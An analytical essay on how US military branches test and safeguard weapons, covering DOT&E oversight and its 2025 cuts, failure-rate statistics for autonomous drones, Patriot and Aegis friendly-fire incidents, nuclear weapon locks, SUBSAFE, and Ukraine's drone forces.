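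In 1988, with the office in place, GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* found that operational tests still tended to make weapons look better than they would probably be in combat. But by 1997 GAO had studied 13 weapons and found that DOT&E had made the testing more realistic and thorough, often over the objections of service officials, who thought the extra tests unnecessary or too expensive.

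One of the 13 was the Longbow Apache, an upgraded attack helicopter. DOT&E insisted that the Army put older Apaches through the same exercises for comparison. The older helicopters had 34 friendly-fire incidents, and the Longbow had none. This gave Army aviators strong evidence for a budget fight, so a strict outside test can help the branch that wants the weapon.

### What each tester can block

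| Who tests | What they look for | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer and the service's program office | Whether prototypes meet the contract | They can hold back a faulty design, but both want the program to continue |
| The service's test agency | Whether ordinary troops can use the weapon successfully in realistic conditions | It can report failure, but the service's leaders decide what to do about it |
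| The service's weapon safety boards | Whether the weapon is safe to store, carry, arm and fire | They can withhold a safety clearance, though senior officials may accept the risk |
| DOT&E | Whether tests of the programs it oversees are adequate, and what the results mean | It can reject a test plan, and full production of a major weapon has to wait for its report |

A service test agency, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, is separate from the offices that buy weapons. It is therefore a reasonable check when one branch of the service is enthusiastic about a weapon, but a weaker one when the whole service wants it, as the Army wanted the Sergeant York.

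Safety boards, such as the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, focus on accidents like a warhead exploding in storage or a missile launching unintentionally. A drone could meet all their requirements and still be bad at telling a tank from a tractor. The Pentagon's drone manager and the officials who conduct senior reviews can also stop a weapon.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a drone completes *n* trials without attacking a wrong target. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can take as an upper limit the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

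(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this a 95 per cent upper bound. The shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

If five Army branches each insist on their own version of the drone, and each tests its version 60 times without a failure, each can show only that its drone fails less than about 4.9 per cent of the time. If they had shared one drone and flown the same 300 tests without a failure, they could have shown a rate below about 1 per cent. Even with one failure in the 300, the limit would be about 1.6 per cent.

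The branches can't get the same benefit by pooling the trials of five different drones. Suppose four versions never fail, but the fifth has a cheaper camera and attacks the wrong target 3 per cent of the time. It still has a 0.97^60 chance, or about one in six, of passing all 60 of its trials. The Army would then announce a failure rate below 1 per cent for a drone whose true rate is 3 per cent. Pooling is also misleading if the drones are identical but the conditions differ, since results from a desert range are a poor guide to how a drone will behave in a forest or against an enemy with decoys.

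The trials also have to be independent. Sixty passes over the same tank on the same sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to 60. The Army's experimentation centre had this problem when it counted the Sergeant York's 1,200 chances to engage, because chances in the same half hour shared a gun, a crew and the weather.

A software update can invalidate much of this testing. If engineers change how the drone recognises targets, the results of the 300 trials may no longer apply. At 10 flights a day, 300 trials take six working weeks, so a company that updates its software every two weeks would have changed it three times by the end. Engineers can sometimes show that an update affects only the battery display, say, and keep the earlier results for everything else. That is harder with a neural network, because new training can change how it responds to things the engineers weren't trying to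 fix. Steckler describes driverless cars that were trained on crash data and learned to swerve so violently that they crashed more often.

If every branch used the same drone, they would all share its faults, and an enemy who found a way to fool it could fool the whole Army at once. That is a good reason for a branch to want its own version, but the branch should then also be willing to pay for several hundred trials of it.

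### Fewer independent testers

In December 2024 DOT&E issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Under the manual, testing continues after fielding because new data or software can change how such a system behaves. This requires specialists who can follow a program for years.

Less than six months later, on 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut most of its staff. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said the office did redundant work that the law did not require, and the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

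GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff took on more programs than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. One gap was in electronic warfare, which matters for testing autonomous weapons because jamming is a main reason for building them. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. The office had recovered a little by January 2026, when GAO counted 45 authorised civilian posts.

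DOT&E had 265 programs on its oversight list in 2024 and 173 in 2025, partly because of staff cuts and partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programs. But the office also stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new infantry rifle, the XM7, after reporting that the rifle would probably have a critical failure during a 72-hour mission. Since the office dropped a new infantry rifle, it is unlikely to add a small drone to its list.

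Many new weapons now go through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototyping and fielding. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts as of February 2026. DOT&E staff told auditors they worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. A branch with a weak drone would have a motive to do so.

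The Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027, according to Liang. Congress had already passed a law requiring the defense secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would give the director more duties.

By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had also removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to the letter released by Senator Warren's office. A rival branch, a reporter or a member of Congress without the right clearance could previously use those reports to find out which weapons were failing.

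### Drones as consumables

Hegseth's July 2025 order to treat small drones as consumables also lets colonels and Navy captains buy and test them without waiting for a central office. The order covers drones of up to 55 pounds, which units no longer have to track as lasting equipment. Hegseth wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance", according to Fox News. Air Force Times' *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices* reports that he also told the service secretaries to "modify or delete" policies that overregulate testing, training, buying and fielding.

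Weapons boards now have 30 days to respond when a unit asks to arm a drone. They can still refuse, but a board with a small staff and a long queue may not have time to review each request carefully. The order that set this deadline also lets commanders test non-lethal autonomous drones in controlled settings.

The order gives established branches less control over small drones. An infantry colonel no longer needs Army aviators' approval to try one. But the colonel who chose the drone also evaluates it, so the conflict of interest now lies with the unit rather than the service.

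It also spreads the evidence across brigades. A brigade that flies its drone 10 times without a failure has shown only that the drone fails less than about 26 per cent of the time. Thirty brigades that each fly the same drone 10 times without a failure could show a failure rate below 1 per cent, if they recorded their flights in the same way and someone collected the results. Hegseth's plan includes a shared online list of approved drones with performance evaluations, which could bring these results together, but only if colonels report failures.

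### What went wrong with the drone boats

A Navy test off California in the summer of 2025 exposed a software fault that stalled a drone boat. While officials tried to fix it, another drone boat hit the stalled boat from the side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which reported the collision that August, also described an accident some weeks earlier. A drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the sea before rescuers pulled him out.

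People familiar with the tests blamed both human error and software problems, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. The Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired the technology for the test, paused its contract with that company.

The Sergeant York's designers had a similar problem. They used a proven chassis, radar and guns, which the Army expected to reduce the risk, but making the parts work together was much harder than the Army had assumed. The Air Force may face the same difficulty with its uncrewed wingmen, because it is buying the aircraft from some companies and choosing their mission software separately.

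The boat accidents do not prove that the Navy was careless, because tests should produce failures, and it is far better for the boats to fail off California than in the Taiwan Strait. The accidents would be worrying if the Navy had treated the trials as a demonstration for visitors and planned to buy the boats whatever the results.

### The case for speed

Soldiers can also die because a weapon arrives late. Suppose a drone would save four soldiers a month, and testing delays it by six months. Twenty-four soldiers would die because of the delay, so the tests are worth it only if they prevent more deaths than that, perhaps by finding a fault that makes the drone attack its own side. Someone who insists on perfect reliability is ignoring the soldiers who have to fight without the drone.

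Ukraine has acted on this reasoning. Testing and approving an uncrewed system there used to take one to two years and can now take as little as two weeks. Soldiers find the remaining faults themselves. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it", one of them told Steckler. Combat also produces data that no American test range can match, because a real enemy is jamming the drones and hiding from them.

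American testing can be much slower. The Navy's MQ-8C, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew a year after the Navy signed the contract, but it went through six more years of development and assessment before it was cleared for operations. Five years after that, the Navy decided to retire it.

People who want to field weapons quickly have some statistical support, because the earliest trials reduce uncertainty the most. Twenty trials without a failure lower the upper limit on the failure rate to about 14 per cent, and 60 lower it to 4.9 per cent. Another 240 lower it by only about four percentage points more. Stopping after 60 may be sensible for a $500 drone that a soldier steers all the way to the target, but those last few points could matter a great deal for a weapon that chooses its own targets near friendly troops.

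Steckler accepts much of the case for speed but argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing instead of gutting it. He thinks cheap drones can go to the field early, while a new fighter may deserve years of evaluation. He also points out that Ukraine's approach suits drones with human pilots, and that failure is less tolerable when the machine is fully autonomous. Even for cheap weapons, skipping tests can waste time. Early tests of the Switchblade drones that the Pentagon bought through Replicator did not include enough jamming, and the drones performed poorly in Ukraine.

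The evidence that independent testing causes the delays is also weaker than critics of testing suggest. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015) cites a government audit that disputed industry's claims about the cost and delay. POGO campaigns for more testing, so it is not neutral, but the history of the Sergeant York gun supports the same conclusion. The Army skipped tests to try to field the gun in six and a half years, but by the time Weinberger cancelled it, the Army expected to need ten. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that leading companies test early and repeatedly and still get complex products to market fast.

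Field data can miss failures when the weapon is autonomous. A Ukrainian pilot watching through a drone's camera can see it miss, but if a drone searches for targets out of radio contact and hits a farmer's truck, its owners may record a successful attack. The Senate committee's draft would require records of target choices and failures, which could help if the drone transmits its data before it explodes or its memory survives. The records would also depend on officers reporting accidents with weapons that they or their branch had fought to buy.

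## How branch habits produced different safeguards

A weapon's safety also depends on the people who operate it after testing ends. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are useful to compare because both are air defence systems with similar capabilities. Patriot travels on trucks, while Aegis links the radars, computers and missiles of a cruiser or destroyer. Both can detect, classify and fire at an aircraft or missile without human approval, though an operator can intervene. But the Army taught its crews to trust the system, while Navy crews learned to worry that it might fire by mistake.

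### The shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both people in the Tornado.

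British investigators found several contributing causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault the aircrew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft could answer. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types sold around the world. Narrower criteria based on Iraq's weapons might have excluded the Tornado.

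The investigators thought the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, puts the time at less than 10 seconds (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). If Hawley is right, better training could have done less to save the aircraft than the investigators' estimate implies.

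Two days later an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. Nobody was hurt. By then commanders had told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) describes how this precaution failed about a week later. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the missile killed the pilot.

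Both errors were rare compared with the number of aircraft in the sky. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. The share of flights that Patriot shot down was

2 / 41,000 ≈ 0.005 per cent,

but the share of Patriot's engagements that were against friendly aircraft was

2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18 per cent.

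When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a tiny error rate means that a large share of the targets are wrong. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success because no Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged did any damage.

### How the Army came to trust Patriot

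Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. An engineer told him that the rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there in a nuclear war would be hostile. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

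That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, when crews needed automatic firing to engage Iraqi Scud missiles in time. The Army came home very pleased with Patriot, but Hawley heard reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning about overreliance on automation. The Army then assigned less experienced crews over the following years and trained them less. After the 2003 shootdowns, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

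The Army's air defence branch had also changed its training. In a 2003 briefing, the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied" (Government Executive, 2003, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*). The branch's own inquiry criticised its "rote drills" and found Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little preparation. British investigators had called the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, which could also be true if the Army's standard was too low.

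The way the branch judged its commanders made the training standard hard to raise, even if nobody wanted unsafe crews. Hawley told Paul Scharre, for his book *Army of None* (2018), that the Army rated Patriot commanders on how many trained crews they had ready. A commander who made the training harder would have had fewer crews to report. The Army also moved soldiers to other jobs before they became very good at this one.

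### How Aegis crews set their automatic modes

Months before a deployment, officers and senior sailors on an Aegis ship write rules, called doctrine statements, for how the system should respond to particular threats. They might let it fire by itself at cruise missiles, which leave little time to react, but require a sailor to approve every shot at an aircraft. The captain approves the rules, and only the captain or an officer with the captain's written authority can activate them.

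When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew first check whether anything there could trigger the rules by accident. They do this with the Fire Inhibit Switch turned off, so no electrical signal can launch a missile unless someone turns the switch's key.

Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer *Ramage*, had a crew demonstrate the modes to Scharre in a simulator. With every step under manual control, the crew launched a missile in under a minute. In Auto-Special, the mode in which Aegis needs no permission to fire, the missile launched within a few seconds, but only after an officer had turned the key. The officer turned it back as soon as the missile launched. In the last run, the crew destroyed their own missile in flight.

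| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis, as Scharre describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules for automatic firing | Designers, years earlier | The ship's officers and senior sailors, before each deployment |
| When crews use it | By default, under Army guidance from 2002 | When the captain expects an attack too large or fast to handle manually |
| Who decided | In the Tornado case, a second lieutenant aged 22 | Galluch, who had 18 years' experience on taking command |
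| How crews practise | Mostly standard drills | By testing their own rules with the weapons disabled |

The Fire Inhibit Switch and the Patriot units' standby order worked in nearly the same way, with the computer set to fire once a person took a single action. Aegis crews had rehearsed what would happen when they turned the key, but the Patriot units had improvised their arrangement during a war, and an officer overlooked what a routine-sounding order would do.

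Scharre's account of Aegis relies heavily on a proud captain and a prepared demonstration, so it probably shows the Navy at its best. But Hawley, who worked for the Army, also thought the Navy handled its system better. The Army later tested a larger Patriot command centre, modelled on the one aboard Aegis cruisers, because it no longer considered "two people inside a van" enough.

### Iran Air 655

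On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The airliner was climbing along its normal route and sending a civilian identification signal, but the ship's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. They fired two missiles four minutes after it appeared on their screens, killing all 290 people aboard.

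The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had given the crew accurate data. The accident was almost the reverse of the Patriot shootdowns, because people overrode a machine that was right. Scharre thinks Aegis would not have fired at the airliner under well-written automatic rules. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) conclude in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that a preference for human decisions carries its own risk, especially under stress.

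*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the accident to the design of the software. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued for a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Aegis went to sea without one, so sailors had to compare altitude readings in their heads or on paper during combat. One reconstruction also suggests that the computer gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Sailors who asked about the old number would then have received accurate information about the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

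Ding finds the same pattern in Patriot's development. In both programs, engineers fixed the main design before operators had much chance to use it, and problems appeared only when they were expensive to correct. This seriously challenges an explanation based on crew habits, because better crews would still have had poor tools. But early design decisions do not explain why the Army responded to known classification errors by teaching crews to trust the system. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and the Army left this out of operator training.

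Hawley says the Navy spent heavily on safer ways to use Aegis because of the *Vincennes* accident, and that its senior Aegis officers were "absolutely paranoid" about a repeat. Scharre was therefore comparing a Navy community that had already had a disaster with an Army branch that was about to have one, and the Navy may not have been more careful before its accident.

### How much the mission explains

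Patriot crews had a harder job than Aegis crews in some ways. A ballistic missile can leave them only seconds to act, and if they hesitate, it may hit a city or a barracks. In 1991, one Scud that Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers. An Aegis captain has ten or twelve people on watch, and they mostly protect a ship they know well. Aegis crews also use their system every day at sea and can see whether they identified real aircraft correctly. Patriot crews in peacetime often have little to do but watch their screens.

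The mission only partly explains the difference in safeguards. When crews have little time, deciding in advance which aircraft the system should ignore matters more, as Aegis crews do when they write their rules. Before the war, the Army could have tailored Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles to Iraq, without slowing the crew during an engagement. It could also have warned the crew about known errors.

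Aegis crews might still have shot down the Tornado. In a 1991 manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, the Navy warned sailors that identification equipment can fail and told them to send aircraft to look at a silent contact. But if there was no time for that, sailors were to make the same assumption as the Patriot crew: "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

The safety records are hard to compare too. When Scharre wrote in 2018, no Aegis ship had repeated the *Vincennes* disaster in nearly 30 years, but few had faced sustained air attack with friendly aircraft nearby. Aegis ships began facing those conditions in the Red Sea in late 2023, and in December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18, whose two aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's habits probably reduce the risk, but a long peacetime record is weak evidence of how well they work in conditions like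 those of 2003.

The Navy's care with Aegis also did not extend to every system on the same ships. In 2017 the Aegis destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Ding reports that the crew had too little training on the touch-screen steering system, and that the Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts when it modernised the controls. The people who bought the steering equipment had not learned the distrust of automation that surface officers applied to their weapons.

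### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons offer another comparison because the same government imposed similar locks on different services decades apart. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver explains that leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use, and never to work otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorized use but can also stop a weapon from working when leaders order its use. Officers tend to worry more about a weapon failing in war, while civilians tend to worry more about unauthorized use.

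The pressure to put locks on nuclear weapons came mostly from outside the services. Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, recommended them in 1958. In December 1960 members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist from Los Alamos. Agnew later recalled seeing only one young American sentry guarding German aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, were already working on a lock. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries.

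Army and Air Force units in Europe were the first to get locks on their nuclear weapons. These units benefited because the locks addressed the objections of critics in Congress who might otherwise have tried to end the sharing of weapons with allies. The Air Force's Strategic Air Command mostly resisted the locks until the 1970s.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the lock would not delay a launch. The Air Force later denied that such a code had ever enabled a missile. If Blair was right, the command kept the locks that civilians wanted but made them mostly ineffective.

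The Navy's submarine missiles went without such locks the longest. Submariners argued that an attack might destroy the headquarters that held the codes, leaving submarines unable to retaliate after a surprise attack, which was their main purpose. They also pointed out that no terrorist or foreign soldier was likely to board a submerged submarine, and that a launch required several crew members to cooperate. The Navy's first missile submarine went on patrol in 1960, but the Pentagon did not decide until the 1990s to fit the submarines with a device that requires a code from outside, with 1997 as the target date.

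Weapons got locks roughly in order of their risk of theft. Bombs on foreign airfields were the most exposed and missiles on submarines the least, so the Navy's exemption may have been reasonable. But many nuclear weapons on the Navy's surface ships also lacked locks, even though the ships called at foreign ports. The Navy's attachment to independent command at sea explains this better than the risk of theft does. Still, the submariners had a strong argument about lost communications, and the Pentagon overruled it only after the end of the Cold War had made a surprise attack less likely.

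### What organisations learn from near-accidents

Locks address deliberate misuse, but nuclear forces also had many accidents that almost became much worse. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, used these accidents to test two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). High reliability theorists think an organisation can run dangerous technology safely if it makes safety a priority, trains constantly and learns from mistakes. Normal accidents theorists think some systems are so complicated, and leave so little time to correct errors, that serious accidents will eventually happen anyway.

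Sagan found more support for the pessimists. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing the car's lights to stop them. Extra alarms had made the system safer against saboteurs but also created a new way for it to fail.

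Nuclear forces had reasons not to learn much from such events. People who report a mistake may harm their own careers, and secrecy keeps other units from hearing about it. Senior officers can protect themselves and their programs by blaming the operator on duty, which leaves the design unchanged. They can also treat a near-accident as proof that the safeguards worked, because nothing exploded.

Later inquiries fit this pattern. By Ding's count, the Navy's investigators mentioned the captain of the *Vincennes* more than 70 times in their report and never mentioned RCA. After the *McCain* collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but held no one accountable for the steering software. The Army's board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the Patriot launchers to ready status. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them.

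After the shootdowns, the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications, and the general who ran the air defence school asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how the branch had reached this point. But in 2007 Hawley described friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 as still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new Patriot software. Officials mostly ignored these problems when they then asked for approval to release the software. Ten years later Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that crews still changed jobs too soon.

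The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations during the war, imposed a simpler remedy. After the F/A-18 shootdown, it took away the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. As an outside service, it could forbid Army crews to fire much more easily than it could improve their performance. The restriction protected aircraft, but Hawley thought it effectively removed Patriot from the fight, because there is often no time to ask permission to stop a ballistic missile.

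### Submarine safety after the *Thresher*

The US submarine force changed itself more thoroughly. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, though some analysts blame an electrical fault. The reactor shut down, and the crew could not force enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface.

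The Navy had a warning before the ship sailed. Shipyard workers had tested 145 of its brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14 per cent below standard. The *Thresher* had roughly 3,000 such joints, so if the sample was typical, the number of substandard joints was about

0.14 × 3,000 = 420.

The Navy let it go to sea without testing the rest.

Within months the Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program. It covers the parts that keep water out and those that bring a flooding submarine to the surface. For these parts, the Navy requires written evidence, rather than a shipyard manager's assurance, that the material, workmanship and tests met the standard.

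Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, explains in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) how the Navy divides authority under the program. The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has accepted. A third group checks that everyone has followed the rules. A manager who is late and over budget therefore cannot save time or money by approving a weaker pipe. The Sergeant York's managers faced no such restriction when they cut testing to meet a deadline.

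The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one at sea, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which it had not fully certified under the SUBSAFE program. This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the early submarines were primitive. Only three of the 16 sank after the Second World War, one after a fire and another after a collision. SUBSAFE would have done little to prevent either. Still, flooding has not sunk a certified submarine in more than 60 years.

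The program has limits. It doesn't stop a captain from making a dangerous manoeuvre, as happened in 2001 when the submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese fishing training ship, the *Ehime Maru*, and killed nine people. The written evidence can also be false. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the results of strength tests on steel for submarine hulls for about 30 years before a colleague noticed in 2017.

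### Why submariners kept a strict standard

Admiral Hyman Rickover had set strict rules for submarine reactors well before the *Thresher* sank. His organisation, Naval Reactors, controls the Navy's nuclear propulsion from design to disposal and belongs to both the Navy and the Energy Department. Its director serves an eight-year term under an order that President Reagan signed in 1982 and Congress later made law, so a defense secretary or top admiral who wants a shortcut will usually leave office before the director does.

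Naval Reactors also influences who rises in the submarine force. Its director interviews officers who want to join the nuclear program, and they must later pass its engineering examination to qualify for command. Inspectors examine how each crew runs its reactor, and a bad result can damage the captain's career. This is the kind of promotion pathway Rosen describes, except that officers advance partly by proving that they follow a safety standard. A Patriot commander, by contrast, could look better by certifying more crews to a lower standard.

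The strict standard served the branch's interests too. A serious reactor accident could have led foreign governments to close their ports to nuclear ships and Congress to stop funding the ships. The standard also gave Rickover great power over ship design and other officers' careers. Nuclear submariners might have been less enthusiastic about rules that another branch wrote and enforced.

The history of Naval Reactors suggests that a branch can adopt strict rules without first having a disaster of its own, and the Patriot shootdowns suggest that a disaster may not be enough to produce them. One possible reason is that the Patriot missiles killed people from outside the Army, a British crew and a Navy pilot, while the sinking of the *Thresher* killed submariners and shipyard workers. But the Navy also changed how it used Aegis after shooting down Iran Air 655, whose passengers were not American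 sailors. The size of that disaster and the publicity may have mattered more than who died.

A separate technical authority seems to matter more consistently, although it may not be fully separate from development. Naval Reactors both develops reactors and judges their safety, which looks like the conflict of interest that Congress created independent testing to avoid. But it does not have to deliver the rest of the submarine on time, and it stays responsible for the reactor throughout the ship's life. It would therefore have to deal with the results of a poor decision for decades, whereas a program manager who accepts a doubtful part may be in another job before it fails.

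A good technical standard can still make a system less safe in other ways. Some analysts think that the reactor procedures of 1963 made it harder for the *Thresher* to regain power and drive itself to the surface. Naval Reactors later developed a faster way to restart a reactor. It had the engineers to work out which risk was greater and the authority to change the procedure on every nuclear submarine. Hawley could warn the Army of a similar problem with Patriot, but could only recommend that it act.

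## Evidence from other countries

A Ukrainian brigade that neglects its drones can lose its positions within weeks, whereas the US Army had years between wars to act on Hawley's warnings about Patriot. If rivalry still affects who gets drones in Ukraine despite this pressure, it is not limited to peacetime.

American history suggests looking for competition from outside the group in charge. DeVore (2020), in *Reluctant innovators*, argues that the pilots who ran the Air Force and naval aviation never chose to put drones ahead of crewed aircraft, and that politicians knew too little about the technology to force them to. The pilots gave way when the CIA, the Army and the Navy's surface officers began to compete with them.

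### How Ukraine got a drone branch

Ukraine's outsiders were mostly volunteers and junior commanders. In early 2023 Ukrainian brigades formed what OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, calls the world's first uncrewed assault companies. Long War Journal's *Ukraine bets on unmanned systems with expansion of best drone units* (2025) reports that many of these companies grew into battalions and a few units became separate regiments or brigades. Robert Brovdi, a grain trader known as Magyar, volunteered in the first days of the 2022 invasion and rose to command one of the best drone brigades.

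President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, on 6 February 2024. Its first commander, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, took over in June. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *The Drone Line* (2025), senior officers saw Sukharevskyi as an upstart because the president had promoted him, a brigade commander, over their heads. Sukharevskyi had to defend the plan for the branch nearly ten times in the office of General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief.

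Syrskyi, however, says in the Kyiv Independent's *Syrskyi denies rift with Fedorov as Zelensky considers his dismissal* that he initiated the branch himself. He became commander-in-chief two days after Zelensky's order, so he would have had to propose the branch while he was still head of the Ground Forces.

Ukraine's new drone branch started without the country's strongest drone units, which belonged to the Ground Forces, the National Guard and the Security Service. In early 2025 the Ground Forces also received the Drone Line, a project to expand five of the best units and station them behind weaker infantry. One source told Ukrainska Pravda that the drone branch had earlier turned this project down and preferred striking 60 to 100 kilometres behind the front to fighting within 10 or 15 kilometres of it. If that is right, the branch had a favourite kind of mission within months of its creation,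 as older branches do.

The commander of one Drone Line regiment recalled that each regiment received about 4 billion hryvnias ($96 million) and that their recruits needed only 30 days of basic training instead of 45. But three of the Drone Line's five units had come from Ground Forces brigades. After losing its drone unit, K-2, the 54th Brigade found it much harder to hold its positions. An infantry commander who objected to such a transfer would have been protecting troops as well as the brigade's institutional interests.

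In June 2025 Zelensky put Brovdi in charge of the branch, and Brovdi brought the Drone Line into it. By September his old brigade and K-2 had left the Ground Forces, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two top Ukrainian drone units complete transfer from Ground Forces* (2025). Brovdi was still a major and had volunteered a little over three years earlier. A new American robotics officer could wait decades for a comparable post. War shortened the wait in Ukraine mainly because the president was willing to ignore the normal promotion path.

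Syrskyi said in Odessa Journal that the Unmanned Systems Forces' share of the damage done to the enemy had grown from 4 to 33 per cent since the summer of 2025. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* later put the branch's share of hits at 35 per cent, with 2.5 per cent of the armed forces' personnel. Some of this growth came from existing units transferring into the branch. For example, if the branch made 4 of every 100 hits and units that made another 20 joined it, its share would rise to 24 per cent with no increase in total hits.

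Officials also count different things. Syrskyi attributed about 60 per cent of all fire damage to drones and 40 per cent to artillery. Zelensky said that drones caused about 96 per cent of Russian casualties in March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Second drone brigade in two months*. Both could be right, since a shell that wrecks an empty trench does damage but causes no casualties. Artillery and drone officers could each cite the figure that favours their own branch when budgets are discussed.

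### The dispute of 2026

Mykhailo Fedorov, who had overseen the growth of Ukraine's drone industry as digital minister, became defence minister in January 2026. According to RUSI's *The Dismissal of Ukraine's Defence Minister*, his audit found that poor leadership was badly hurting about 20 of Ukraine's 120 brigades. He wanted to merge them into better ones, and to give people and equipment to commanders who used technology to save lives.

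Syrskyi formed three more brigades instead. When the ministry tried to strengthen innovative units, the military gave the 425th Assault Regiment priority for personnel, and the regiment kept making infantry attacks that brought heavy losses. Fedorov said in Euromaidan Press' *Fedorov breaks his silence* that the General Staff also refused for six months to sign documents he needed to reorganise the ministry.

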